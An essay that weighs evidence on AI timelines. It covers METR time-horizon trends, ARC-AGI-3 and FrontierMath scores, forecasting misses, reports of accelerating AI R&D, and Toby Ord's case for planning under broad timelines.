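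In November, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on six newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable scored 82% on this work and Astra 65%. Benchmarks give a clear view of these systems, but in this case they did not show the large difference in how far each had to go.

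### Slow effects and slow capabilities

Kurzweil made the obvious reply to much of this at the 2007 summit. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had pointed out that neither global economic growth nor the rise in life expectancy had accelerated over the past century. Kurzweil answered that his claims about acceleration were mainly about information technology. He was right that a lack of acceleration elsewhere doesn't refute those claims. Hospitals and software firms can be slow to benefit from AI while AI itself improves very fast.

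Kapoor and his co-authors would agree, since they expect rapid progress. Their thesis and the figures on software releases are both about when society will change, so their relevance to a timeline depends on what is being forecast. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. A delay in clinical trials would be strong evidence against a forecast that AI will cure most diseases by 2035, but no evidence against Mollick's judgement. People who argue about "the singularity" often conflate what AI can do with how it changes society, and so does a sceptic who cites slow adoption against an early date for AGI. Slow adoption could hold back capability only indirectly, for instance by cutting the revenue that pays for research.

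This reply does not undermine the CRUX and Epoch results, because they measure what the systems can do. But each measures a shortfall at one moment, so it does not show how fast the systems are improving. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. He still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. By October the group had removed one simple task, drawing basic charts, from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

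If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. That would be very fast, but Hong and colleagues warned in October that a score of 65% does not necessarily mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have been earning the easier points. The remaining 18 points could take a few more months, or much longer if they contain most of the difficulty.

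## The case that AI is past the slow stage, and what divides the two sides

Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s. That is more than three times the twenty years of failure that Saffo says come before an overnight success. People who expect AGI soon can therefore accept everything he says about slow beginnings and argue that AI's slow beginning is over. Saffo also warns that people underestimate the speed of change after takeoff, and on this view the sceptics are now making that mistake.

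*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual history of AI as a long preamble followed by a revolution that began around 2012. That history fits the enthusiasts' case, but the twenty-year rule adds little to it, because the rule puts takeoff in the 1970s if the count starts in the 1950s and in 2032 if it starts in 2012.

A better argument starts from measured trends, which the maxim doesn't address. A forecast based on a trend can still be wrong, because the trend may change or may measure the wrong thing.

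### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the details. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

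P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon falls sharply as the required reliability rises. With b = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

| METR's reading published | Model | 50% time horizon |
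|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | about 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The last two figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few tasks left that it could not do. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

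*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, partly from a report in The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

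These numbers can be used to estimate when AI agents would manage year-long tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty times a 40-hour week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would get there in the middle of 2028, and at the older pace of about seven months, in early 2030. Whether an agent that can do a year-long software task counts as AGI is a separate question.

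METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

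However, multiplying a task's length by a given factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Some of the earlier growth in horizons therefore took less improvement in ability than it seemed to. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length, as METR assumes, so this is only a weak objection to the recent trend.

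### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

AI's scores have risen even faster on two tests designed to be hard for it. One is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which is the fairer figure to compare with March and still a rise of about 70 percentage points in eight months.

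Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too nearly solved to distinguish between models. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain most of the 90-point rise.

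Anyone who concluded from the ARC-AGI-3 scores in March 2026 that AI was years from this kind of reasoning would have been wrong by November, and would have made the second of the two errors Saffo describes.

### Forecasts checked against events

If people generally underestimate AI at this stage, most of their forecasts should have predicted slower progress than occurred. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

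Her first forecast was lower than the reported working week. With under a month of the year left, her correction looks too high, although METR has changed its tasks in the meantime and may yet measure a stronger model.

An earlier miss went the other way, overestimating the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. He had treated very fast progress as a real possibility, not as his central forecast, so the error was mild.

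Two people's informal checks can't establish which way experts lean. The change in opinion over a longer period is more informative. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, reproduces a chart of the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Over five years, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. If the forecast had been right all along, it would have fallen by only about five years. So the forecasters either expected AGI far too late at the start of that period or expected it too early at the end.

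Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the same shift in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (1 April 2025). She recalls that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" timelines said nothing suggested it would come in the next 30. By 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics were giving dates between about three and twenty years away. Many sceptics now expect a wait that Saffo would consider normal for an overnight success.

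Toner was describing people who follow AI closely. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that a room full of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. The commenter thought the physicists might know too little about AI, but that people in technology might also know too little about physics. Agreement among forecasters is also worth less than it seems if they all read the same charts.

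### When the benchmark is the clear view

A sceptic can reply that a benchmark is itself a clear view. Its questions and scores are exact and its maximum score is known, so one can easily mistake reaching that maximum for reaching the larger goal. A score of 97.6% shows that a model can do nearly everything on the test, but not how much the test leaves out.

Ramez Naam presses this point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He used Epoch's index of benchmarks to reconstruct the horizons that METR's method would predict for recent models, then compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had released on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was only about 12 minutes, and he found that it grew far more slowly between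 June and October than the METR trend would suggest.

Part of this gap may come from whose time each measure counts. METR times people who are new to a project, as a freelance contractor would be, and it warns that someone who knows the project would be faster. If OpenAI's times reflect what its own staff would need, it would list a shorter time for the same job. Some of the tasks that employees set may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But METR agrees with him on the main point. The agents it tests do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, and worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program scores it.

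The likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers. This is easy in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and hard when success is vague or takes months to show. METR's November update included some tasks where success is hard to check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Both can be true only if the bar was lower than real usefulness. Either way, the models are improving at judgement, from a low starting point.

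### A capability or its effect on society

One side may be predicting when AI will gain a capability, and the other when that capability will affect society. Toner prefers not to use the term "AGI" because experts mean such different things by it.

Ord also uses a mountain analogy, in his case to explain why the term "AGI" is still useful. Hikers on the plain see a peak rising through a cloud. The cloud is AGI, and the clear air above it is superintelligence. From far off the cloud is plainly a place, but unlike Saffo's traveller, the hikers lose sight of their goal's edge as they reach it and can't agree whether they are in the cloud yet. Ord thinks it is already "getting a bit misty".

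For planning, Ord prefers to forecast when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. He expects it to arrive some time after AI has the raw intelligence for it. In his interview with Wiblin, he compared a new superintelligence to the most brilliant graduate imaginable, who would still lack the experience and relationships that a chief executive needs. He guessed that the superintelligence would take between six months and 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job.

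People who doubt AI's capability should change their minds if models start to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees on new, open-ended tasks, month after month. That would do little to persuade people who doubt that society will change quickly. They would have more reason to change their minds if software releases, which have risen much less than coding activity, began to catch up, and if the same happened in fields with slower gatekeepers, such as medicine.

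### Before takeoff or after it

METR's doubling times have been getting shorter. Greenblatt put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. An S-curve doesn't predict this, though it looks like takeoff. On the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − f), which is highest at the beginning and only falls. A rising percentage rate must have another cause, such as a series of new methods, faster-growing budgets or AI speeding up its own development.

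Franco and colleagues ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question. The answer matters because growth that comes from spending will slow when investors lose patience, whereas AI doing AI research could make growth self-reinforcing.

METR looked for the second kind inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away.

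This is the strongest evidence that the slow stage is over, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The range is also wide, and a speedup of 1.3 times would be only a modest change for anyone outside Anthropic, though the company would welcome it.

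A sceptic should be less doubtful if Anthropic released the evidence and it held up, or if progress kept accelerating at a company whose spending had levelled off. An enthusiast should be less confident if doubling times lengthened for a year while spending continued to rise.

### Whether the trends will reach AGI

METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing. It does not fit an S-curve because the early part of the curve would not reveal the ceiling. The lack of slowing so far is evidence that growth will continue for a while, but we can infer little from it about whether growth will continue far enough.

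The trend may not need to continue that far. Cotra points out that people break long projects into shorter pieces. If that always worked, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. She thinks it probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months and require understanding the whole project.

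If AI's performance on real work lags its performance on METR's tasks by Naam's factor of 33 but improves at the same rate, it is about five doublings, or some 18 months, behind. That delay does little to support the view that AGI is decades away. But if performance on real work improves much more slowly, as Naam found over four months, the delay grows every year and METR's curve is a poor guide to AGI.

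Much therefore depends on the growth rate for work that no program can score. Two or three years of company data like OpenAI's, collected the same way throughout, should change minds on both sides. But Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Acting without a date

Ord thinks most people should hold "broad timelines" instead of trying to settle the matter. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, since that would mean giving equally well-informed people who disagree almost no chance of being right.

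Experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading voice for short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Ord rejects two convenient responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date in the range suits you, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans only for the other 80%. The other is to wait until the evidence is clear, by which time only crude measures would be left. He wants governments to prepare much more for AI arriving early, when society would be least ready. He also wants some people to found research fields, train students and write books, because those efforts could be worth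 a great deal if AI comes late. He recommends that individuals specialise while the community as a whole balances its efforts between early and late arrival.

Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value and is the better choice if it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times as much as an immediate project that is sure to finish in time. The chance of being too late is slightly over half on Kokotajlo's dates, so the book would have to be worth a bit more than twice as much. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. In that case, he and Kokotajlo could disagree by eight years about the median and still give the same advice.

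Ord concedes that work aimed at early dates is more neglected and so may do more good per person, but the calculation leaves this out. Someone who thinks this advantage is large can accept his spread of dates and still aim most of the work at the next few years. New benchmark scores would change few minds on this last disagreement. Better evidence would be a count of the people and money already devoted to preparing for each case, which Ord admits he doesn't know.
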